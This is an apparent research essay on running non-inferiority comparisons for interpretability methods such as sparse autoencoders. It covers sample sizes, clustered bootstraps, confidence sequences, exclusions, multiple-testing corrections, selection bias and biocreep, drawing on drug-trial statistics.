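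These numbers are uncertain because s is estimated from five runs on one SAE. By Chanin's calculation, the true s could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the comparison could need anywhere from 3 to 64 runs instead of 8. On three other SAEs, s was between 0.003 and 0.006, which would mean four runs or fewer. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, because it treats s as known. Correcting for this raises the 8 runs to 9.

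Measuring s on the SAEs in question is therefore safer. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. The reference and null-method runs used to set the margin can also serve as this pilot.

### Adding training noise

The 8 runs leave out training noise, so they can support a claim about two particular SAEs but not about the methods used to train them. In Chanin's experiment with four close variants, 71% of the variance came from the training seed and another 24% came from variation between checkpoints of the same run.

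As a rough calculation, if the 24% were all evaluation noise with a standard deviation of 0.009, the training seed would add a standard deviation of about 0.015. For a margin of 0.015, the formula would then give 30 training runs per method, each evaluated once. Each SAE in that experiment took about three hours to train on one GPU, so the 60 runs would take around 180 GPU-hours, plus about 30 for evaluation.

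Using a less noisy benchmark may reduce the number of evaluation runs needed. On the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with five features, s was 0.002, and a margin of 0.005 would need 4 evaluation runs instead of 69. Vafaii and colleagues also found a standard deviation of 0.002 across training seeds for one group of SAEs on this test. However, the researcher would have to set a new margin, because the reference's advantage over the null method differs between tests.

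### Comparing the methods on the same items

The researcher should score both methods on the same items. Some items are hard for every method, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's on each item.

Suppose the benchmark marks each item right or wrong. The difference on an item is 1 if only the reference gets it right, −1 if only the new method does, and 0 if they agree. If the methods disagree on 10% of items and are equally good overall, the variance of this difference is 0.10. Krishnamachari's sample-size formula for paired data, with the margin in place of the smallest improvement worth detecting and 90% power, gives

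n = 0.10 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/0.02² ≈ 2,600 items

for a margin of 0.02. If the two methods had an accuracy of 80% and each was tested on separate items, the researcher would need about 8,400 items per method.

With 2,600 items, the methods would disagree on about 260. If the reference alone was right on 140 of these and the new method alone on 120, the observed loss would be 0.008. The upper end of the interval would be 0.0198, so the new method would narrowly pass, but it would fail if the split were 141 to 119.

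Two methods given the same random seed may still be tested on different items because, as Krishnamachari points out, they may use up random numbers at different rates. Drawing the items once, saving the list and using it for both methods solves this. Alternating between the methods during the evaluation also helps, because if a company updates its judge model halfway through, the change affects both.

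### Clustered data

A sample of 2,600 items is enough only if the items are independent. But prompts often come from templates, and a method that fails on one prompt from a template is likely to fail on others. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between differences within a template. With 100 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.05, the comparison needs about 15,600 items.

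A clustered bootstrap handles this in the analysis by resampling whole groups instead of single items. For a comparison of two training methods on a set of datasets, it works as follows:

1. Draw training runs at random with replacement for each method, keeping all the scores from a run together.
2. If the claim extends beyond these datasets, draw whole datasets with replacement too, using the same draw for both methods.
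3. Calculate C − T from the resampled scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 97.5th percentile of the results is the upper end of the interval, which has to be below M.

Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than about eight independent units. Many SAE papers train only three or five seeds. With so few, a t-interval calculated from one average per training run is safer, provided the averages are roughly normal.

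### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers often look at the results while an evaluation is running and stop when the answer seems clear. With an ordinary 95% interval, this raises the error rate above 2.5%, because checking after every run and stopping as soon as the upper end falls below M gives the new method many chances to pass by luck.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a solution for tests that intervene on a model. The method starts by defining the estimand, which is the exact quantity that the study estimates:

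θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the population of inputs, Π is the population of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Averaging Y over D and Π is the same idea as averaging over P in the earlier definition of a claim, and the choice of Π matters just as much. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits and swapped parts of its internal state between images. One simplified version matched the original network's answers 98% of the time when each part had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% when the chance was 50%.

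The method then offers several kinds of interval. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. For a number of interventions n fixed in advance, the 95% interval extends √(ln 40/(2n)) either side of the average. A half-width of 0.01 therefore needs about 18,400 interventions. (The usual normal approximation needs at most about 9,600, but its error rate is only approximate.)

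Asiaee uses confidence sequences to let researchers check results as they collect data. These are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, *all* contain the true value, so researchers can safely stop at any point. The Hoeffding version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points. This requires many interventions, about 139,000 for a half-width of 0.01.

The other version is based on betting. For each possible value of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval excludes any value whose gambler has reached $20. When the scores vary little, gamblers betting against wrong values win quickly and the interval becomes narrow.

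| Interval | Safe to check early? | Half-width after 2,000 interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed sample | No | 0.030 |
| Hoeffding, confidence sequence | Yes | 0.070 |
| Betting, confidence sequence | Yes | about 0.005 on GPT-2 circuits |

### What the intervals change

Asiaee tested five indirect object identification (IOI) circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using activation patching to measure how much of the model's normal behaviour each circuit restored on a corrupted prompt. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for all five.

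With the Hoeffding sequence, the data don't support any ranking of the circuits, because a gap of 0.013 is much smaller than the half-width of 0.070. With the betting sequence, the intervals for the lowest score (7 heads) and the highest (13 heads) narrowly avoid overlapping, but those for 3 and 13 heads overlap. These comparisons are between circuits of different sizes, so they don't show whether one discovery method is better than another.

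They can still illustrate a non-inferiority claim, since a smaller circuit is easier to understand. The 3-head circuit scored 0.964 and the 13-head circuit 0.972. If we combine the ends of the two betting intervals, the loss from using the smaller circuit is at most about 0.02, so it would pass with a margin of 0.03. With the Hoeffding intervals, the loss could be almost 0.15. A real claim would also need a null method, such as three heads chosen at random.

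On the digit network, Asiaee compared merging neurons with deleting them at random, using the same inputs and interventions for both. Merging led to fewer disagreements with the original network, by 0.033. This difference is smaller than the Hoeffding half-width of 0.067 but larger than the betting half-width of 0.016, so only the betting interval supports it. The researcher should therefore choose the type of interval in advance, along with the margin. Otherwise, they could pick whichever interval gives the result they hope for.

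Asiaee's method also lets researchers focus on interventions where they expect failures, then reweights the results so that they still estimate the original average. This helps to find failures, but showing good performance can take more tests. In one case, confirming a match of at least 90% took 131 tests instead of 64.

None of these intervals includes training noise.

### Dropped features, failed runs and filtered prompts

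In drug trials, some patients stop taking their assigned drug or switch to the other one. Investigators can analyse all patients in their assigned groups (intention-to-treat) or only those who followed the plan (per-protocol). *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) explains why neither analysis is automatically the cautious choice.

Including every patient in the analysis usually makes the groups more alike. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's drug, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Excluding the patients who switched can bias the result in either direction, because they may have been sicker than the rest.

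Benchmarks have the same problem when features, runs or prompts are missing. Suppose a benchmark samples 1,000 features from each of two SAEs. All the reference SAE's features can be scored, and they average 0.84 on automated interpretation. In the new SAE, 200 features never fire, and the other 800 average 0.85. Excluding the silent features is the lenient choice here, because it makes the new SAE look slightly better than the reference. If the researcher instead counts the silent features as guesses, with a score of 0.5, the new SAE's average falls to 0.78, which is 0.06 below the reference.

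Including prompts on which the language model can't do the task can make it easier to conclude that the new method is no worse. Suppose the model can't do the task on 40% of prompts, so both methods get the same score on them. If the new method scores 0.03 lower on the remaining prompts, its average loss over the full set is only 0.018. Including the 40% therefore moves the observed loss from above a margin of 0.02 to below it.

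Counting a failed training run makes non-inferiority harder to show if the run used the new method, and easier if it used the reference. Counting a failed run of the null method makes the reference's advantage over it look larger, which permits a wider margin.

An exclusion can bias the comparison if its cause is related to the method. In Chanin's audit, a change in a software library initially made every RAVEL run fail. Fixing the code and rerunning the test was harmless, because the fault affected all SAEs. Chanin also discarded artificial SCR tasks with too few examples, which left 9, 11 and 12 tasks under three seeds. The filter was the same for every SAE, so it favoured none of them, but it did exclude rare features from the conclusions. A feature that never fires or a training run that collapses is different, because the method may have caused it.

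A script that falls back on the reference when the new method fails is the closest match to patients who switch drugs. Suppose this happens on 10% of items and the new method's true loss equals the margin of 0.015. The measured loss would be about 0.0135. With the 8 runs per method calculated earlier, the chance of wrongly passing would rise from 2.5% to about 5%. With 69 runs, it would be about 16%, because the estimate would tend to fall closer to 0.0135, which is below the margin.

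The researcher should analyse the results both with all runs included and with the excluded runs left out, and claim non-inferiority only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin in both analyses. For the analysis that includes all runs, the plan must state what score a missing result will get. Krishnamachari adds that the researcher should write down the reasons for exclusion before running anything, never exclude a run because of its score, and report how many runs were lost. The failure rate is itself a result, since a training method that collapses one time in five is worse than its successful runs suggest.

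Agreement between the two analyses doesn't prove non-inferiority. Mo and colleagues describe an arthritis trial that compared reducing patients' medication with continuing it. Of the patients assigned to reduce, 37% stayed on the full dose, often because their disease was poorly controlled, and 15% of those assigned to continue reduced theirs. Both analyses found non-inferiority, but both were probably biased towards it. Including everyone mixed the two treatments within each group, while excluding those who switched left milder cases in the reduced-dose group. When many results are missing for reasons connected to the method, the researcher needs to fix the cause and rerun the comparison.

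## Handling many metrics, models and variants

The calculations so far involve one score and two methods, but real comparisons usually have more of both. Chanin's audit of SAEBench covered 34 scores, and a researcher can repeat each one for several layers, language models and versions of the new method. Each extra test is another chance for the new method to pass or fail by luck. Whether false passes or false failures are the bigger problem depends on how the claim is worded.

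### "Every metric" and "at least one metric"

Suppose a researcher tests non-inferiority on eight metrics, each with its own margin. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false pass and a 90% chance of passing if the two methods are equally good. For simplicity, assume the eight results are independent.

To claim that the new method is no worse on *every* metric, the researcher needs all eight tests to pass, but doesn't need to correct for false positives. If the new method is unacceptably worse on even one metric, the claim is made only if that metric's test passes by mistake, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring all eight passes does reduce power, the chance of succeeding when the claim is true. If each test independently has a 90% chance of passing when the two methods are equally good, the new method would pass all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

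To claim that the new method is no worse on *at least one* of eight metrics, the researcher has to make each test stricter. Otherwise, if the method is unacceptably worse on all eight, the chance that at least one test passes by mistake is 18% (1 − 0.975⁸).

The FDA's current guidance on trials with several outcomes, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), makes the same distinction. No correction is needed when a migraine drug must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. But if a burn treatment could succeed by either speeding up healing or reducing scarring, a company that tests both has to correct for having two chances to succeed.

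The FDA doesn't let companies loosen the individual tests to make up for lost power, and it advises caution about requiring success on more than two outcomes. Benchmark researchers can add runs instead. To pass all eight tests 90% of the time, they need 98.7% power on each. For one-feature sparse probing with a margin of 0.015, that takes 13 runs per method, not the 8 calculated earlier. They can also base the claim on fewer metrics. A claim about SAEs could use the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which depends on when features fire, and RAVEL, which also depends on their directions. With two metrics at 90% power each, the chance of passing both is 81%.

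Scores from the same SAE are often positively correlated, which would raise the 43% and lower the 18%. Researchers rarely know by how much, so it is reasonable to assume independence when planning.

The same applies to models and layers. In *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 was no worse than prompting in one of the four settings, using a margin of 0.1 and ignoring noise. The claim "no worse in at least one setting" would be true but of little use to someone working with the other three.

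The three-arm comparison is an "every" claim too. Because the researcher needs all three results, none of the tests needs a correction.

### Three ways to correct

Correction procedures work with p-values. In a non-inferiority test, the p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new method if its true loss were exactly M. The p-value is below 0.025 exactly when the upper end of the 95% interval lies below M.

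The table shows invented p-values for four metrics, in an order the researcher chose beforehand. "Pass" means the researcher can claim non-inferiority on that metric while keeping the chance of any false claim at or below 2.5%.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.007 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| RAVEL | 0.001 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Automated interpretation | 0.030 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
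| Explained variance | 0.012 | Fail | Pass | Not tested |

- **Bonferroni** divides the 2.5% equally among the metrics, so each p-value has to be below 0.025/4 = 0.00625. Only RAVEL passes.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.025/4. If it passes, the next smallest only has to be below 0.025/3, then 0.025/2, then 0.025. The procedure stops at the first failure. Here, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.012 pass, and 0.030 fails.
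- **Fixed-sequence testing** uses the full 0.025 for each metric but follows the planned order and stops at the first failure. Sparse probing and RAVEL pass and automated interpretation fails, so the researcher can't claim anything about explained variance, despite its p-value of 0.012.

Holm never passes fewer metrics than equal-share Bonferroni and makes no assumptions about how the metrics are correlated, so it is a good default when no metric matters more than the others. A fixed sequence suits a claim whose metrics have a clear order of importance, but one failure blocks every later metric. If automated interpretation had come first, nothing would have passed. Bonferroni also allows unequal shares. A researcher who had reserved 40% of the allowance for sparse probing could have used a threshold of 0.010 there, and its p-value of 0.007 would have passed. The FDA lets companies choose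 the procedure but wants them to do so before the trial.

Correction also matters when a researcher reports an upper limit on the plausible loss for each metric instead of a verdict. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so with eight independent metrics there is an 18% chance that at least one true loss exceeds its limit. Setting each limit 2.73 standard errors above the estimate, instead of 1.96, reduces that chance to 2.5%.

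### Non-inferiority first, superiority second

The superiority test that can follow non-inferiority on the same interval needs no correction, because there is never more than one false claim available at the full 2.5% risk:

- If the true loss is M or more, both claims are false. Superiority requires the whole interval to lie below zero, which is also below M, so the researcher can't make the second mistake without making the first.
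- If the true loss is between zero and M, non-inferiority is true and only the superiority claim can be false.
- If the new method is truly better, both claims are true.

Testing superiority after non-inferiority can raise the chance of a false claim once the plan includes another metric. Suppose a researcher shows non-inferiority on sparse probing, then tests superiority on sparse probing and non-inferiority on RAVEL. If both further claims are false, testing each at 2.5% gives almost a 5% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. The FDA suggests putting all the tests in a single order or splitting the 2.5% between the two further tests. The EMA's draft guideline asks companies to plan the sequence in advance even when the non-inferiority and superiority tests use the same confidence interval.

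Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, accept the statistics but object that the rule favours the new treatment. Their example is the comparison of celecoxib with naproxen in PRECISION, a trial of the heart risks of three painkillers. The margin allowed celecoxib's rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths to be up to 1.33 times naproxen's. If the true ratio were 1.14, celecoxib would count as non-inferior. If it were 0.88, the same difference in the other direction, celecoxib would count as superior, although naproxen would be well within the same margin when compared with celecoxib. Ganju and Rom would call celecoxib "statistically better but clinically similar" in the second case and reserve clinical superiority for a ratio below 0.75 (1/1.33).

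Their objection applies to the RAVEL result in the opening table. The cheaper SAE led by 0.011 to 0.019, so it was superior on that test. But with a margin of 0.02, the reference SAE would also count as non-inferior to the cheaper one. A researcher who considers a loss of 0.02 unimportant can't consistently present a gain of 0.015 as a major advance. The simplest solution is to report the size of the lead next to the margin.

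### Falling back from a failed superiority test

Researchers more often want to switch from a superiority claim to a non-inferiority claim than the reverse. For example, they hoped to beat the reference, but the interval for C − T was −0.010 to 0.012, so they now want to claim that their method is no worse.

If the researchers set a margin of 0.015 beforehand, their claim that the new method is no worse is sound. The order of the tests doesn't change the interval or the two thresholds, so it doesn't change the chance of a false claim. If they had no margin, it is too late to set one now.

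Having a margin isn't always enough to justify changing a trial's objective after it has started. The EMA draft due to replace *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000) calls such a change "rarely acceptable." For example, the reference drug may be unsuitable for a non-inferiority test, or the trial may lack assay sensitivity.

A paper meant to show that a new method beats an SAE can have the same faults, such as a poorly tuned reference or no null method. But benchmark researchers can usually fix these faults and run a new comparison with fresh seeds, whereas a drug company would need another trial.

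### Choices made after seeing the scores

The corrections above assume that the number of tests is known. Often a paper reports only one comparison that the researchers chose from many. They may have tried several layers, sparsity levels (how many features fire at once), reference methods or subsets of the benchmark and kept the combination that looked best. Choosing the margin after seeing the results has the same effect. The FDA's guidance on multiple outcomes applies the same reasoning to trials that compare several doses, time points or groups of patients.

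Suppose a researcher builds ten equally good variants of a method and scores each one once on one-feature sparse probing, where Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.014 too high. That is nearly the whole margin of 0.015. If all ten variants were really 0.015 worse than the reference, the highest-scoring one would appear to be only about 0.001 worse on average.

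| Equally good variants tried | Average excess, one run each | Average excess, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

An ordinary confidence interval around the best variant's score doesn't account for the researcher having picked it from several. If the researcher knows the reference's score precisely and all ten variants are truly worse than the reference by exactly the margin, the chance that the best-scoring one passes is 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

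These figures include only evaluation noise. If we also include noise from training seeds, roughly estimated at 0.015, the winner of ten variants, each trained and scored once, would look about 0.027 better than its training method really is. In Chanin's experiment with four close variants, a researcher who used only one training seed could have reported any of three variants as the best, depending on the seed.

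The excess is smaller when the variants really differ in quality, because quality then has more influence on which one wins. On the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with five features, where the evaluation noise is 0.002, the excess for the best of ten variants would be only about 0.003.

Selection can also work against the new method. Among 100 equally good methods on a leaderboard, the top score is about 0.023 too high on the noisier test. Using that score as the reference makes a new method look worse than it is. Rerunning the reference method with fresh seeds removes this excess as well.

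Asiaee lists selection among many circuits and components as one of four statistical problems in evaluating interpretability claims. Being able to check results early doesn't solve it. In the comparison of five GPT-2 circuits described earlier, the intervals for the lowest and highest scores barely missed overlapping, but those two circuits stood out only after the results were in. For all five intervals to hold at once with 95% probability, a simple Bonferroni correction would require each hypothetical gambler to reach $100 instead of $20. That would widen the intervals, perhaps enough to make those two overlap.

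### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The best remedy is to test the chosen variant on data that played no part in choosing it. The researcher can try any number of variants on one set of runs, then pick a winner and fix every setting before comparing it with the reference on the new data. On average, the winner's chance advantage from the first set disappears, because the noise in the new data is independent of the choice.

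The data have to be fresh in the respect that could have influenced the choice:

- New evaluation seeds are enough if the claim is about one trained SAE on a fixed benchmark.
- If the claim is about a training method, the researcher has to retrain the winner with new training seeds.
- If the claim extends to other tasks, the test needs datasets that the researcher didn't use for the choice.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose classifiers on validation data and scored them on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Validation scores alone would have hidden this drop, because an extra option can never lower the best validation score.

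Separating the two steps also requires fewer runs. With ten variants, the researcher could run each once, then run the winner and the reference eight times each, for a total of 26 evaluation runs. Testing all ten variants with a Bonferroni correction, and giving each a 90% chance of passing if it is as good as the reference, would take 13 runs for each variant and for the reference, or 143 in total. Choosing a variant from single runs may mean picking a mediocre one, but the final test is still valid.

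Without fresh data, the researcher has to correct for every variant they tried, including those they abandoned. Readers can't make this correction unless the paper reports how many variants the researcher tried.

### False discoveries in interpretability

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

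*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the model had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

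Other false discoveries are harder to remove. The researchers trained linear probes for sentiment on every layer of the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and repeated this on 100 copies with random weights. The trained model's probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than the random copies' probes at any layer. In a similar test on parts of speech, the trained model's probes did significantly better than the random copies' probes only at the middle layers.

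The probes' advantage over guessing was real, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have prevented the mistaken conclusion that BERT's training produced the sentiment information. Even a random model passes on information about the words. Corrections protect only against luck, so a non-inferiority claim also needs a null method to guard against comparing with the wrong baseline. Chanin's shuffled SAE, for example, would pass a non-inferiority test on sparse probing with any correction.

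The two safeguards also interact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates a p-value from B random copies as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, so no layer could pass, however good its probe was. The researcher would need about 240 copies for a layer to be able to pass.

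These experiments show that common methods can produce false discoveries, but they don't show how many published claims are false. Neuroscientists have given different groups the same dataset and research question, and the groups reached different results. Having several independent teams evaluate the same set of SAEs would show how much "on par" verdicts depend on the analysts' choices.

### Averaging metrics into one score

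A researcher can avoid multiple tests by averaging the metrics and testing the average once. This is statistically valid, but the average can hide a large loss on one metric.

Chanin's shuffled SAE lost 0.407 on RAVEL and almost nothing on automated interpretation and two versions of sparse probing. Its average loss over those four tests is 0.102, which would still exceed any reasonable margin. But if RAVEL were averaged with 27 scores on which the shuffled SAE lost nothing, the average loss would fall below 0.015. Adding enough metrics that can't detect the damage would make the shuffled SAE look no worse, before allowing for noise.

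One noisy metric can also make an average noisy. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs was 0.004 for RAVEL and 0.083 for TPP with 50 features deleted. If their errors are independent, the smallest reliable difference for the average of the two metrics is about 0.042, roughly ten times that for RAVEL alone.

Drug trials often combine outcomes by counting patients who have at least one of several events. The FDA considers this reasonable when the events are of similar importance, but warns that a benefit on a minor event can hide harm on a serious one. In RENAAL, a trial in patients with diabetes and kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling of a blood marker of poor kidney function, and only 29% were deaths. The FDA therefore wants companies to examine and report every component. Companies must correct for multiple testing if they want to claim a separate effect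 on a component, but not if they only want to understand the combined result.

A combined score may work better if each item has to succeed on several measures at once. For migraine, the FDA suggests counting a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other chosen symptom are gone. RAVEL could similarly count an edit as a success only if it both changes the target fact and preserves the others. An edit that does nothing would then score zero, rather than about 0.5 as it does now. The new score would need its own null method and margin.

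When the metrics measure different things, the safest claim is that the new method is non-inferior on each important metric, with the average as a summary. A researcher who bases the claim on the average should fix its components and weights in advance and report the loss on every component.

### Should exploratory research correct at all?

Statisticians and scientists disagree about how widely these rules should apply. In their *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) welcomed the FDA's guidance for clarifying an area that had become "quite confused (and confusing!)".

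One argument against correcting exploratory work for multiple tests is that its purpose is to find ideas worth testing. If a researcher searches 10,000 SAE features for signs of deception, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0000025 and could discard a real but modest signal. A false lead wastes only a follow-up experiment, which in interpretability often takes little time or compute. It is also unclear whether to count all the tests in a paper, in a project or in a researcher's career, and each choice gives a different threshold.

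An uncorrected search, however, produces many false leads. If none of the 10,000 features is related to deception, about 250 will still pass at the 2.5% level. A researcher who looks at the top few will probably find a plausible explanation for some of them, and readers may mistake the explanation for a result.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a compromise between the two positions. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, rather than the chance of making even one. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share, and counts the first k as discoveries. A researcher who permits a 10% share and gets a list of 50 features can expect about five to be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. This guarantee is adequate for choosing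 features for follow-up experiments, but too weak for a claim that has to hold on each metric.

Both the FDA and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempt exploratory work from correction for multiple comparisons. The FDA does so because companies generally don't use exploratory outcomes to support conclusions. Whether scores are used that way is a useful test for papers too. Someone who scores a new SAE on 34 metrics to see where it is weak doesn't need a correction. If they then use those scores to claim in the abstract that the SAE is "on par" with the reference, they do need one, even if they call the analysis exploratory.

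## How small permitted losses add up over successive comparisons

A new method that passes a non-inferiority test may be slightly worse than its reference. If researchers then adopt it as the reference for the next comparison, the next method can be slightly worse again. Each test compares a method only with its immediate reference, so none measures the total loss. Statisticians call this decline biocreep.

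### The arithmetic of biocreep

In the earlier sparse probing example, a trained SAE scored 0.72 and an SAE with random directions scored 0.69. If a new method must keep half of this 0.03 advantage, its margin is 0.015. Suppose every new method loses as much as its margin allows and then becomes the reference for the next one. The table shows how much of the 0.03 is left.

| New methods so far | Margin recalculated as half of what is left | Margin fixed at 0.015 |
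|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | −0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | −0.030 |

If researchers recalculate the margin each time, the fourth method has 6% of the original advantage. If they copy the margin of 0.015 from the first paper, the second method is no better than random directions and the third is worse.

This worst case is unlikely, because a method whose true loss equals the margin passes only 2.5% of the time, and two such passes in a row would happen about once in 1,600 attempts. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. With 18 runs per method and a margin of 0.015, a new SAE that is really 0.005 worse has a 90% chance of passing. Six such steps would add up to the full 0.03, and all six would pass 53% of the time.

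Small losses add up to biocreep only if new methods tend to be worse than the ones they replace. If new methods are better as often as they are worse, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and the tests filter out the largest losses.

Mo and colleagues add that the decline can be faster when patients switch to the other group's drug, because worse drugs can then pass, and each one that does lowers the standard for the next trial. Benchmark scripts that fall back on the reference method would have the same effect.

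### How uncertainty builds up

In a chain of comparisons, researchers often test only the first method against a null method. They have to work out the latest method's advantage by adding up the steps, and every step brings its own error. If the steps are independent, the standard error of the total is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_k²)

Suppose researchers compare methods on one-feature sparse probing, using eight runs per method for each comparison, and the noise matches what Chanin measured. Each difference then has a standard error of 0.0045. The first reference method beats the null method by 0.030, and each of the next four methods scores 0.003 below the one before. The confidence interval for each loss has an upper end of 0.012, which is below the margin of 0.015, so all four methods pass.

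The fourth method's estimated advantage over the null method is 0.030 − 4 × 0.003 = 0.018. Five comparisons went into this estimate, so its standard error is 0.0045 × √5, or about 0.010, and its 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.038. After four successful tests, the data no longer show that the latest method beats random directions. (Training noise would widen the interval further.)

A researcher who treated the third method's advantage as exactly known would include only the error from the last comparison. The interval would then run from 0.009 to 0.027, and the fourth method would look clearly better than the null method.

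Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, give a medical example of how strict a test becomes when it accounts for uncertainty in the earlier comparison. In a lung cancer trial, the risk without docetaxel was 1.78 times the risk with it, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.86. Suppose a later drug, pemetrexed, had to keep half of this benefit. Under the synthesis method, it would pass only if the observed risk on docetaxel were at least 1.01 times the risk on pemetrexed, so pemetrexed would have to look slightly better than docetaxel. The fixed-margin method would require a ratio above 1.14.

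### A simulation of 11 trials in a row

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated sequences of 11 trials to find out how often biocreep would lead to the approval of useless drugs. Each sequence began with a trial comparing a first drug with a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. The first drug was effective, since patients on the placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug.

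Each trial had 500 patients per group and ended after 100, 376 or 500 bad outcomes. The researchers drew each new drug's true effect at random from a bell curve centred on either the first drug's effect (a ratio of 1.5) or a lower one (1.36 or 1.17). To pass, a new drug had to keep half of the reference drug's effect, as judged by the synthesis method. In most of the simulations, the approved drug with the highest estimated effect then became the reference for the next trial.

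The researchers ran 1,000 sequences for each combination of settings. They called a drug ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or less, and harmful if its ratio was below 1. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which at least one such drug was approved, under the worst combination of settings in each case.

| Conditions | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
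| Effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Effects fall steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Effects fall steadily, and new drugs' average quality follows the current reference | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Effects fall steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the reference | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| All three problems together | 44.0% | 35.9% |

(Everson-Stewart and Emerson write that ineffective drugs got through in up to 48% of sequences when the analysis ignored the uncertainty, but the highest figure in their detailed results is 44.0%.)

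When effects stayed constant, biocreep was rare. In a typical setting, the quality of the reference drug went up and down over the ten trials instead of falling steadily. Larger trials reduced the worst figure from 6.0% to 1.0%.

Larger trials helped much less when effects fell. In this part of the simulation, the drugs worked only in some patients, and the share of those patients fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Even with 500 bad outcomes per trial, up to 10.2% of sequences approved an ineffective drug. More data can't correct an outdated reference effect, which is why the constancy assumption matters so much in a long chain.

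The first trial's estimate also mattered. In one setting with falling effects, 19 of the 1,000 sequences led to the approval of an ineffective drug, typically around the ninth trial. The first trial's estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in those sequences and 1.74 in the others. The true ratio was at most 1.5, so both averages were too high, probably because a sequence could start only if its first drug beat the placebo.

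Overestimating the first effect makes every later margin too wide. Suppose an SAE's true advantage over the null method is 0.03 but the first paper reports 0.05. A margin of half the reported advantage is 0.025, so the next method could lose more than 80% of the true advantage in a single comparison.

Odem-Davis and Fleming are less reassuring in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015). They found that the risk of approving insufficiently effective treatments may be high even when the standard treatment's effect stays constant. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as a failure only if it was barely better than a placebo or worse. But Odem-Davis and Fleming considered cases such as pneumonia, where an antibiotic that works, but much less well than the best one available, would harm patients.

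The stricter definition suits interpretability better, because a method can beat random directions and still find far fewer faults than the best alternative available to an auditor.

The simulations also differ on whether the choice of reference matters. Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared two policies, one that used the approved drug with the highest estimated effect and one that used whichever approved drug would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass. The worst figure was 6.0% under both policies. Odem-Davis and Fleming found that the choice of reference affects the risk, and they recommend using the best available treatment.

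### Evidence from real trials

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 completed trials in a public register. To their surprise, the new treatments did slightly better on average than the standard ones. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average", but warned that individual trials could still lead to the approval of worse treatments.

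*Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) found a similar result in 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. On average, the risk on the new treatment was 0.994 times the risk on the standard one (interval 0.978 to 1.010). Among the 130 comparisons that showed non-inferiority, the ratio was 0.995. Soonawala and colleagues caution that journals may have published the more favourable trials.

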